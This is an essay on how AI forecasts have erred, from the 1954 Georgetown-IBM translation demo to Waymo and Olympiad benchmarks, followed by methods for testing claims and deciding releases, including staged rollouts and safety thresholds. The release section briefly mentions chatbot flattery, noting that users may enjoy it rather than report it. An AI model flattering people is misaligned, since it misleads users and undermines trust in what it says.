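A forecast with a date on it shows how much someone trusted a system, and anyone can check it later. One of computing's first famous demonstrations, in January 1954, prompted several such forecasts that were much too optimistic. Recent forecasts about AI have often underestimated progress.

### Russian into English, 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations within seconds. IBM had built the system with Leon Dostert, a language scholar at Georgetown University. Its press release, *701 Translator* (1954), reported that the machine had translated more than sixty sentences and called the result "an unqualified success".

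The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. Hutchins (2004) explains how it worked in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. The dictionary gave two translations for the stem *ugl-*, "coal" and "angle", and a code told the machine to look at the next entry before choosing. It printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Other rules swapped neighbouring words or left one out.

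The designers had chosen the sentences in advance. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, such as "They prepare TNT" and "Gasoline is obtained out of crude oil". About twenty covered other subjects, and the newspapers preferred these, especially "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". These twenty or so were the weakest evidence, because the designers had written dictionary entries and codes specifically to produce them. No sentence was negative or a question, and no dictionary entry offered more than two translations. Hutchins concludes that the program did translate the chemistry sentences by general rules and could have handled others in the same patterns with a larger dictionary, but it could not have been extended to ordinary Russian.

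Dostert told the audience that the experiment had "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible. He said machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages in "five, perhaps three years". Newspapers also reported his estimate that 100 rules would cover 20,000 words. The demonstration had used one rule for about every 42 dictionary entries, so he was assuming that each rule would cover nearly five times as many words in a larger and messier vocabulary. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected to have a special translating computer ready in three to five years.

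Dostert was also sometimes careful. He called the experiment "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight, and warned that nobody could yet feed a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out. He also wanted research money, and when it came in 1956, his own group studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

ALPAC (1966), a review of machine translation by a committee advising the American government, found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. A system based on Georgetown's mistranslated the term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". In one test,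 readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics papers worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

ALPAC printed such passages next to sentences from 1954 and noted that the earlier sentences were more readable. Hutchins objects that the comparison was invalid because the 1954 system was a showcase built for a small set of sentences. He is right that the comparison can't show the technology had got worse, but ALPAC had described the 1954 text as "simple, or selected" and used it to explain why early results had been "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years.

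### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation longer than almost anyone when he wrote *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). The paper described how quick early progress had convinced many researchers that a working system was "just around the corner". They had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

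A team that solves 80 of 100 problems in two years might expect to finish the other 20 in six months. If each of those takes four months, the team will need more than six and a half years. Its count of solved problems is accurate but of little use for predicting how long the rest will take.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy". Dreyfus defined it as the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in real intelligence, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

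Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists the fallacy first among several common mistakes about AI. People see a machine do something impressive in a narrow field and assume that AI is that much closer to general intelligence. She gives three examples of systems announced as such steps: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson, and OpenAI's text generator GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle people overlook is common sense.

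Mitchell's examples turned out differently. Deep Blue's chess methods did not lead to machines that could do much besides play games. GPT-3, however, was an early version of the kind of model that now writes software and proves theorems, so "step toward general intelligence" describes it much better than it seemed to in 2021. Dostert's comparison has the same difficulty, because Kitty Hawk really was a first step, and an airline was selling tickets about ten years later. An early success doesn't show whether the goal is near or very far away. Testing whether the same method keeps working on harder problems helps to tell which, and Dostert's group found within months that theirs did not.

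### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The New York Times returned to the prediction in May 2025 and found that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper he had spoken too broadly. He said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to read most images together.

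His qualification separates two claims that the original remark had combined. The first is that a program can read certain images better than a specialist, as Google's retinal system did when it caught more sight-threatening cases than the Thai specialists did. The second is that hospitals will then need fewer specialists. This does not follow from the first, because radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and deal with unusual cases.

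His advice was also riskier than his forecast. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, they would have begun to run short of radiologists in about 2021, whether or not the machines were ready.

### Waymo's route to service

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. Waymo, as the project is now called, counts this as the first fully driverless ride by a member of the public on public roads. Earlier that year Chris Urmson, who then led the project, told a TED audience that his elder son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he would not need one.

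That gave the team until about the end of 2019. Waymo began charging passengers in the Phoenix area in December 2018, but usually kept an employee behind the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of that area in October 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. The technology reached most American cities even later or not at all, so Urmson's hope would not have come true for nearly every eleven-year-old in the country.

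Even with fast, steady progress, a dependable service would probably come several years after the first ride. A system that fails on half its trips can still give an impressive ride in its first week. If its engineers halve the failure rate every year, they will need about six years to reach one failure in 100 trips, twelve to reach one in 10,000 and nineteen to reach one in a million.

People who gave up on driverless cars during those years were wrong too. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's own figures, which cover about 127 million miles through September 2025, show a reduction of about 90%.

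The comparison has limits. Waymo's staff carried it out, and they had to estimate how many human crashes are never reported to the police. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, so a system that beats them may still be worse than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo chose the few cities where its cars drove, which get little snow, and its software changed along the way. The miles are also too few to show much about deaths, though the evidence on injuries is much stronger. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would average about 1.4 fatal accidents in 127 million miles and have a 25% chance of having none.

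### Forecasts that proved too low

Bar-Hillel made his own forecast that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether", and he believed he had something close to a proof. His best-known example was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel thought that no program could have such knowledge of the world. Current AI models translate the sentence correctly without anyone having written a rule for it, so his argument that the problem was insoluble failed. He was right for several decades about work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and people still check translations of contracts and medical instructions.

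Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist, made a similar mistake in a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review when he called the success of deep learning "an isolated event". He gave good reasons for caution. He showed that an impressive trend can stop, using the storage on a $400 iPod as an example. It doubled about once a year to reach 160 gigabytes in 2007, and ten more years of doubling would have given 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 had 256. He also pointed out that the programs of the time could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" but could not determine whether a Frisbee is edible. About six years later, chatbots could process the photograph and answer his questions about the Frisbee. To his credit, Brooks had also written that people were probably underestimating AI in the long term.

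Forecasters who had to state probabilities also set them too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, specialists gave an average probability of 8.6% that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records on other questions, gave 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One miss is weak evidence, because events with an 8.6% probability happen about one time in twelve. But the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

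Progress was especially fast on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The early score came from a 50-problem version of the test, and the later one from a corrected set of 43 problems that Epoch published in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all its FrontierMath problems. The early score may have been too low, because a correct solution can be marked wrong when the answer key has an error. But even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the early model had solved all the faulty ones, it would have scored about 47%. The correction can't plausibly account for most of the rise.

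### How far to trust the stories

People exaggerate some of the optimistic forecasts they quote against AI. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and still found plenty of real over-optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978.

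Other quotations look different in context. Simon famously wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that involve dealing with others face to face. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained obvious errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

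A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a fairer picture than any of these quotations. Only 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Anyone who quotes only the boldest remarks from that period is selecting evidence, much as a team does when it shows only its best video.

A popular cautionary tale about neural networks is probably untrue. In the usual version, the American army trained a network to find tanks in photographs. It seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and those of empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, collected dozens of versions for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In some, the tanks are in sunshine and the woods are under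 cloud. In others, the network relied on shadows, the way the film was developed or the quality of spy photographs. The supposed date ranges from the early days of neural networks to the Gulf War.

None of them led Branwen to an original report. The closest real project took place in the early 1960s, when Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall built a system to find tanks in aerial photographs. It worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. Their method removed differences in overall brightness between the pictures, so the system could hardly have made the mistake in the story. Branwen suspects that the legend grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference about what such a network might have learned.

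Dreyfus, who did much to expose careless claims about AI, helped spread the story. He and his brother called it a "legend" in a 1992 article, but his book that year told it without that word. People who warn about overconfidence can also accept an appealing example without checking it. Programs do pick up accidental patterns in their data, and Branwen recommends teaching this with documented cases. One suitable case is Epic's sepsis program, whose scores looked much better once doctors had begun treatment.

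### Whether past victories justify the next forecast

Critics said for decades that neural networks would never be able to do certain tasks, and researchers proved them wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* that these successes have made researchers too quick to dismiss new objections. They accept that deep learning is unusually general, that experts' knowledge has sometimes proved less useful than expected, and that larger networks have kept improving.

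They argue that success at recognising objects or transcribing speech is poor evidence of success at predicting whether someone will commit a crime or do well in a job. The picture or recording already contains the right answer, whereas the prediction depends on events that have not happened yet. They point to research in which complex methods barely beat simple statistical formulas at such predictions. They add that engineers often need five or ten years to turn a working prototype into a product, which researchers may not appreciate if they have mostly worked on advertisements and recommendations, where mistakes do little harm.

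The best reply is that a long record of failed objections is still some evidence against new ones. If critics had declared ten tasks impossible for neural networks and eight had been achieved within a decade, Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, would put the chance for an eleventh at (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 75%. A critic who says "this time is different" then needs to explain why. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason for crime and job performance, but they gave much less reason to doubt that larger networks would keep gaining general ability, and they declined to argue against that view in detail.

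One sceptical reader objected that the essay treats language as a narrow field like chess. But her point supports the reply, because success across something as varied as language is better evidence of generality than success at a board game. The essay's remark that everyone was still waiting for self-driving cars is also out of date, since it was written in 2022, before Waymo's service had spread.

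But the 75% figure depends on a fair list of objections, and nobody seems to have compiled one. People remember the tasks that machines did after critics called them impossible, and forget the ones that machines still cannot do. The figure also assumes that the eleventh task resembles the first ten. Proving critics wrong about image recognition and mathematics is much better evidence that a system will do well on the next mathematics test than that it is ready for use in a hospital.

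### Future capability and present reliability

These cases suggest that experts tend to underrate what AI will be able to do later, while developers tend to overrate how reliably it works now. The table groups the main forecasts by subject.

| Forecast | Mainly about | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: translation in important fields within three to five years | Dependable use | Too optimistic: Georgetown's output still needed human correction in 1962 |
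| Simon, 1957: a computer chess champion within ten years | Capability | Too optimistic by thirty years |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no high-quality automatic translation, ever | Both | Right for decades, then wrong about what was possible |
| Urmson, 2015: no need for his son to drive by about 2019 | Dependable use | Too optimistic: public driverless rides began in one area in 2020 |
| Hinton, 2016: better than radiologists in five to ten years | Both | Right about some images, wrong about the need for radiologists |
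| Specialists, 2022: 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Capability | Too low |

The second half of the pattern holds up fairly well. Every forecast here of dependable use by a certain date was too optimistic, and all of them came from people who had a working system or had seen one. The first half, that experts underrate future capability, fits only recent years. Simon and Good were experts, and they greatly overrated it. Routinely raising expert forecasts of capability would have made them more accurate since about 2020 but less accurate in 1960.

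Outsiders overrate present systems too, as the economists in METR's 2025 trial did with AI coding tools. They were forecasting how useful the tools would be in a particular job, which is closer to reliability than to capability. The pattern may therefore depend more on what is being forecast than on who makes the forecast. A single success is enough to show a capability, and people easily expect one to arrive later than it does, but to judge a system's reliability they have to imagine every way it could fail.

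Six forecasts chosen because they are well known cannot settle this. It would help to ask every forecaster for the date when a system will first do a task and the date when it will succeed at it 99 times in 100.

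## Methods for testing a claim before believing it

Before running a test, developers can write down what they expect and what would prove them wrong. This lets them learn whether they trust a system too much without waiting years. There are several ways to do this, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers can usually analyse the same data in several reasonable ways. They can leave out odd cases, compare different groups or change what counts as a success. If a researcher tries five independent analyses on data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. She may then come to believe that the analysis that produced it was the right one all along.

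A researcher who preregisters a study writes down her hypotheses and analysis before she collects any data, so that she can't later fit them to the results. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers also judge the plan, and the journal promises to publish the results however they turn out if she follows the plan, which gives her less reason to hide a disappointing study. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

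If selection inflates the results in ordinary papers, registered reports should contain fewer positive results. In 2021, Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers in psychology, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) counted every hypothesis and took her ordinary papers from the same journals and years as the registered reports. *Registered reports* examined experiments on extrasensory perception and related subjects.

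| Comparison | What counted as positive | Registered reports | Ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Support for the first hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony | At least partial support, averaged over papers | 46% | 78% |
| *Registered reports* | Statistically significant tests | 8.4% | 28.4% |

The gap might have an innocent explanation. Because publication is guaranteed, researchers may use registered reports for ideas they doubt, and save their safer ideas for ordinary papers. A simple formula shows how much this could explain. If a share *t* of the hypotheses is true, and *power* is the chance that a study detects a real effect, then

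share of positive results = *t* × power + (1 − *t*) × false-positive rate

With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, registered reports would produce 44% positive results if about half their hypotheses were true. Ordinary papers could not reach 96% positive results even if every hypothesis were true, because the studies would miss a fifth of the real effects. Unless those studies had unusually high statistical power, some selection must have taken place.

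O'Mahony's smaller gap is easier to explain by differences in the hypotheses tested. Counting only fully supported hypotheses, she found 35% in registered reports and 62% in ordinary papers. By the same formula, true hypotheses would have to make up 40% of the first group and 76% of the second, which is possible. The parapsychology comparison is a more direct test of this explanation, because adding each experiment's topic to the analysis did not account for the difference. The registered experiments' 8.4% is also close to the 5% that chance alone would produce. Different hypotheses probably explain only part of the gap in psychology.

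More careful researchers may also prefer registered reports, and O'Mahony's coders knew which kind of paper they were reading. A lower share of positive results also doesn't prove that registered reports are better. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes some separate evidence on quality, from a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about equal for novelty.

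A preregistered plan only helps if it is specific. A developer who preregisters the claim that a system "will perform robustly" has ruled out almost no results. O'Mahony found that hypotheses were no easier to identify in registered reports than in ordinary papers, and she cites a study of preregistrations in which agreement between readers on the number of hypotheses was as low as 14%.

### Scoring forecasts

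Developers who attach probabilities to their claims can measure their overconfidence. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each claim counts as 1 if it comes true and 0 if it does not. The score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and these outcomes, so lower scores are better and 0 is perfect.

Suppose a team gives 95% to each of ten claims and is right about seven. Each correct claim adds 0.05², or 0.0025, and each wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The average is

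(7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.27

If the team had given each claim a 70% probability, it would have scored (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10, or 0.21. Giving every claim 50% would have scored 0.25, which is still better than the score for the team's confident forecasts.

The score also rewards discrimination, the ability to tell claims that will come true from those that won't. The team that gives 70% to everything is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which three claims will fail. If it had given 90% to the seven good claims and 20% to the three bad ones, it would have scored 0.02.

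Ten claims are enough to expose only large errors in a team's confidence. If each claim had a 95% chance of being right, and the claims were independent, a team would get seven or fewer right about 1% of the time. At 85% this would happen 18% of the time, so a team that gets seven right can't tell whether it should have said 70% or 85%. Teams can also score well by forecasting only easy things, so comparing two teams is fair only if both forecast the same claims.

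### Whether calibration training carries over

In calibration training, people answer many questions, state their confidence in each answer, and then see how often they were right at each confidence level. This usually improves their calibration on the kind of question they practised. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that most of the gain came after the first session of feedback, and that it carried over to some other tasks but not all. Later training for the oil industry improved calibration on general questions but carried over only slightly to petroleum engineering, apparently because people did not recognise that the same skill applied.

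Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared feedback on people's own performance with information about the subject they were judging. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Information about the subject did improve it, but also made people more overconfident. An engineer who studies her system more closely may therefore get better at predicting which cases it will fail on while still becoming too confident overall.

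Feedback does not always reduce overconfidence, even on the task people practised. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict prospective jurors' views on physician-assisted suicide and let them consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. Participants rarely looked at the equation, were less accurate than it was and were highly overconfident. Ordinary calibration feedback failed to reduce their overconfidence in two experiments. In a third, an enhanced form reduced it, and participants then used the equation more and made more accurate judgments.

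In one encouraging study, *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, about 60 people practised a visual task over eight sessions. Those who received feedback on their confidence became better calibrated, while a control group who received feedback on the task itself became slightly worse. The improvement carried over to a task they had not practised. But both were short laboratory tasks with immediate answers, and training for intelligence analysts seems mainly to have lowered their confidence without making them better at judging which of their answers were right.

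Forecasting practice on other subjects may not transfer, so developers would do better to practise by making forecasts about their own systems. A team that predicts the result of every internal test gets relevant feedback within days. The team has to record its forecasts before the results come in, because people easily misremember how sure they were.

### Using the record of similar projects

In reference-class forecasting, a forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, looks at the spread of their results and places the new project within that spread. She adjusts for the new project's details only after that. This corrects the habit of imagining each step going reasonably well and adding up the times.

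The psychologist Daniel Kahneman often told a story about a team in Israel writing a school textbook. Its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar groups. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, but he hadn't thought of them when making his own estimate. The team carried on and took eight years.

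A cost estimate can be checked quite mechanically against the records of past projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, used such records to prepare guidance for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004. Under that guidance, a planner who estimates that a railway will cost £100 million should budget £140 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £157 million for an 80% chance.

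Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used records of real projects to compare reference class forecasting with standard techniques, and found that it predicted both cost and duration best. That supports its accuracy for projects with many close predecessors. Using it for a new kind of AI system is a recommendation without the same support, because nobody knows which earlier systems belong in the comparison group. A team that wants good news can choose systems that turned out well, so it should define the group before looking up the results.

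### Imagining failure and listing limitations

In a premortem, team members imagine that their project has already failed, and each writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the exercise, wanted to make it easier for people to voice doubts they would normally keep quiet. The exercise is meant to help teams think of problems they would otherwise miss, which a statistical record cannot do.

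Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. They did not measure whether the lower confidence was more accurate. A premortem would lower confidence in a good plan too, so a team should use it to find things to test. For example, if someone imagines the system failing in poor light, the team can run it with the lamps off and count the failures.

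Machine-learning researchers often know about problems that they do not report. For *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 of them and six experts from neighbouring fields about the limitations of their research. More than half of the participants mentioned the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One said that a paper could be rejected for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Another included only three or four per paper, partly to avoid admitting too much to reviewers. Several said that the field's preference for general results had led them to play down or leave out the limits of their own results.

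Others had trouble seeing the limitations at all. Junior researchers found this hardest, but experienced researchers did not always see them fully either. Two with more than five years' experience said they had no difficulty, then described limitations only as a lack of "generalizability" or "robustness".

Smith and colleagues used the interviews to develop a worksheet. Researchers first look for sources of limitations in their choices, such as the data sets or the measures of success, and in constraints such as time. Then they go through seven types of limitation, such as results that might not hold elsewhere or that users could misread. For each limitation, they record what they could have done differently and what different readers need to know. The list of types comes second because people who saw it first tended to stick to its examples. The exercise takes about two hours.

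Four more researchers tried a nearly finished version of the worksheet on papers they were writing, and all four felt better prepared to describe the limitations. All four worked at the same institutions as Smith and colleagues or with people who did. Smith and colleagues did not measure whether the worksheet leads to more accurate papers, and it can't remove the fear of rejection. It is designed for use after the research, and several participants wanted something similar for earlier stages, when they could still have changed their plans.

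### Fresh data, repeated runs and outside replication

Testing a system on held-out data reveals whether it has learned the peculiarities of its developers' data, but only while the held-out data stay unseen. Once a team has studied the failures and fixed the system, the same examples measure how well the fixes worked, and the team needs new examples to measure how the system will perform elsewhere. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (Biderman and Scheirer, 2020) argues that the only way to know how a program performs in the real world is to test it on freshly collected data from the people or places it will serve.

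They also criticise researchers for publishing scores without error ranges and for ignoring the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. Two models trained the same way but with different seeds can score differently, so a team that trains only one may mistake luck for a better method. This advice is six years old, but in 2026 *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* was still arguing against relying on single runs.

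Repeating each task makes a score more precise, but it helps less when the claim extends beyond the tasks tested. Suppose an AI agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and has an even chance on the rest. A team runs it once on each of 100 tasks. If the claim covers only those 100 tasks, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is 2.9 percentage points, and running every task five times reduces it to 1.3. If the claim covers all tasks of this kind, the standard error is 5 points, and five runs per task reduce it only to 4.3. Running 500 different tasks once each would take the same number of runs and reduce it to 2.2.

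None of these methods corrects a mistake that the whole team shares, which is one reason to have outsiders repeat the work. Makers often report higher figures than independent testers do, and published research has the same problem. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, tried to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Reviewers approved the replication plans in advance, and most replications had enough participants to almost always detect an effect of the original size.

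Tyner and colleagues successfully replicated about 55% of the findings they tested, or 49% when each paper counted equally. Among the results they could convert to correlations, the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because they chose only positive findings, some of which were positive by chance. The sample also isn't fully representative, because they could replicate only what was practical and what researchers volunteered to do.

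The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. Two teams could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether a claim had passed the test, unless they had chosen a definition beforehand.

### A claim written down before the test

A small company has built a program that reads suppliers' invoices and enters the amount due. In its first trial the program got 18 invoices out of 20 right, and the team is delighted. Before testing it again, the team writes down the following:

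- The claim is that the current version, with no further changes, enters the correct amount for at least 90% of invoices.
- The conditions are those of the company's ordinary post, including creased paper, bad photographs, handwriting and foreign currencies. Nobody may rescan an invoice or repeat a failed run.
- The test is 100 invoices drawn at random from next month's post. An accountant who did not work on the program marks the results, and a crash counts as an error.
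- The team will accept the claim at 96 or more correct and withdraw it at 85 or fewer. Anything in between leaves it undecided.
- The team forecasts a 70% chance of getting at least 90 right.

The team next works out how confident the first trial should have made them. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible beforehand, 18 successes in 20 leave only a 35% chance that the true rate is 90% or higher, because many lower rates could easily have produced the same score. The team had also used some of the invoices to fix the program, so it makes a rough allowance by counting each of the 20 as half a trial, which lowers the chance to 30%.

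The same assumptions give a 34% chance of at least 90 correct answers in the new test, about half the team's forecast. The team may have good reasons for its higher figure, such as a strong record with similar programs, but it should write them down now.

| Correct out of 100 | Chance that the true rate is at least 90% (30% before the test) | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 96 to 100 | 97% or more | Accepted |
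| 93 to 95 | 79% to 94% | Undecided, but much more likely than before |
| 90 to 92 | 43% to 68% | Undecided, and somewhat more likely |
| 86 to 89 | 9% to 32% | Undecided, and mostly less likely |
| 85 or fewer | 5% or less | Withdrawn |

A score of exactly 90 would probably feel like a success, but it would raise the team's confidence only from 30% to 43%. The first trial now hardly affects that confidence. If the team ignored it, their confidence would be 98% after a score of 96, 43% after 90 and 4% after 85.

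If the result is undecided, the team should run a larger test and fix its size in advance too, because stopping as soon as the score looks good is another form of selection. The team records the forecast whatever happens. The forecast adds 0.09 to the running total for the Brier score if the program gets at least 90 right and 0.49 if it does not, though the team can learn little about its calibration from a single forecast.

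Suppose the program gets 84 of the 100 invoices right. The team finds that 12 of the 16 errors came from the 15 handwritten invoices. On the other 85, the program got 81 right, or 95%. Somebody will suggest that the claim was always about printed invoices. That may be a sensible claim for the next version, but because the team thought of it after seeing these results, they need to test it on new printed invoices.

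## Deciding whether a system is ready for release

Even when a claim about a system has been well tested, the decision to release it also depends on how much harm its errors would do. Suppose the invoice program does get 95% of printed invoices right. A company whose accountant checks every amount before paying could use it immediately, but one that pays automatically would send the wrong sum for about one invoice in twenty.

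### Thresholds set in advance

A release threshold is a test result, chosen before the test, that commits the developer to an action such as delaying the launch. Developers set thresholds early, just as researchers preregister an analysis, because almost any score can seem good enough once a team has worked on a system for a year and announced a launch date.

Anthropic published one of the first such schemes for AI, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. By then, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy described in general terms which capabilities would require ASL-4 but lacked the detailed "warning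 sign evaluations" promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

A developer learns a lot about its tests in two years and may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but the temptation to do so is greatest when a system is about to reach it. The developer could guard against this temptation by applying each change only to systems it has not started testing.

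Even a fixed threshold can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning should come before the danger. METR had seen extensive private data and still could not say definitely whether the models had crossed the threshold. The invoice team's rule for unclear results was to run a larger test. A developer can do the same and hold the release in the meantime. Having to hold releases also gives the developer a reason to write clearer thresholds.

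### Who can stop a release

The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), because no shuttle had flown with colder O-rings. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when they normally had to prove a launch safe. The presidential commission found that the people who made the final decision never learned of the original advice.

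An organisation can avoid part of this by naming the person who can stop a release and letting anyone who worked on the system object to that person directly. It also needs a rule for when the scores are good but experienced people are uneasy, as happened with the GPT-4o update. For example, an objection could hold the release for three days. The objector describes what she saw, someone designs a test for it, and the named person decides in writing. Good scores count against the objection only if the tests measured what she is worried about.

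Such a rule will delay many good releases. At the rates assumed earlier for OpenAI's testers, it would hold up three good updates for each bad one. If the extra tests always found the fault, stopping each bad update would delay good ones by a total of nine days. That seems acceptable for a change to a chatbot's manner but might be too long for an urgent security fix.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives the system to a small group first and to more people only if nothing serious goes wrong. Waymo staged its release by location, opening driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area more than three years before it opened them to everyone in San Francisco.

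The main reason to release a system in stages is that laboratory tests are too small to find rare faults. The table gives the chances of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations, assuming the conversations are independent.

| Conversations | Average number of appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99% |

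A team that tries 1,000 conversations before release will probably miss a fault that occurs in about one conversation in 10,000. If a service with a million conversations a day gives the new version to 5% of its users for one day, that version will handle about 50,000 conversations, and the fault will appear about five times. If the service gives the new version to everyone, the fault will appear about 100 times a day.

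Someone also has to notice the fault when it appears. If users report only one appearance in a hundred, the chance of even one report from those 50,000 conversations is about 5%. Users may well miss a wrong dose of medicine in a fluent answer, and they may enjoy flattery rather than report it. Reviewers who read a random sample of 1,000 conversations are back to a 10% chance of seeing the fault, so they need to search for the kinds of fault they fear.

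A one-day trial, however many people take part, will miss faults that take months to appear, such as a person coming to rely on a chatbot. The first users may also be unusually skilled or patient. Even if the first stage produces 50,000 conversations without a fault, that result is, by the zero-failure formula, still consistent with a fault rate of about one in 17,000, or 60 cases a day for a service of that size.

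#### Harms that no stage should reveal

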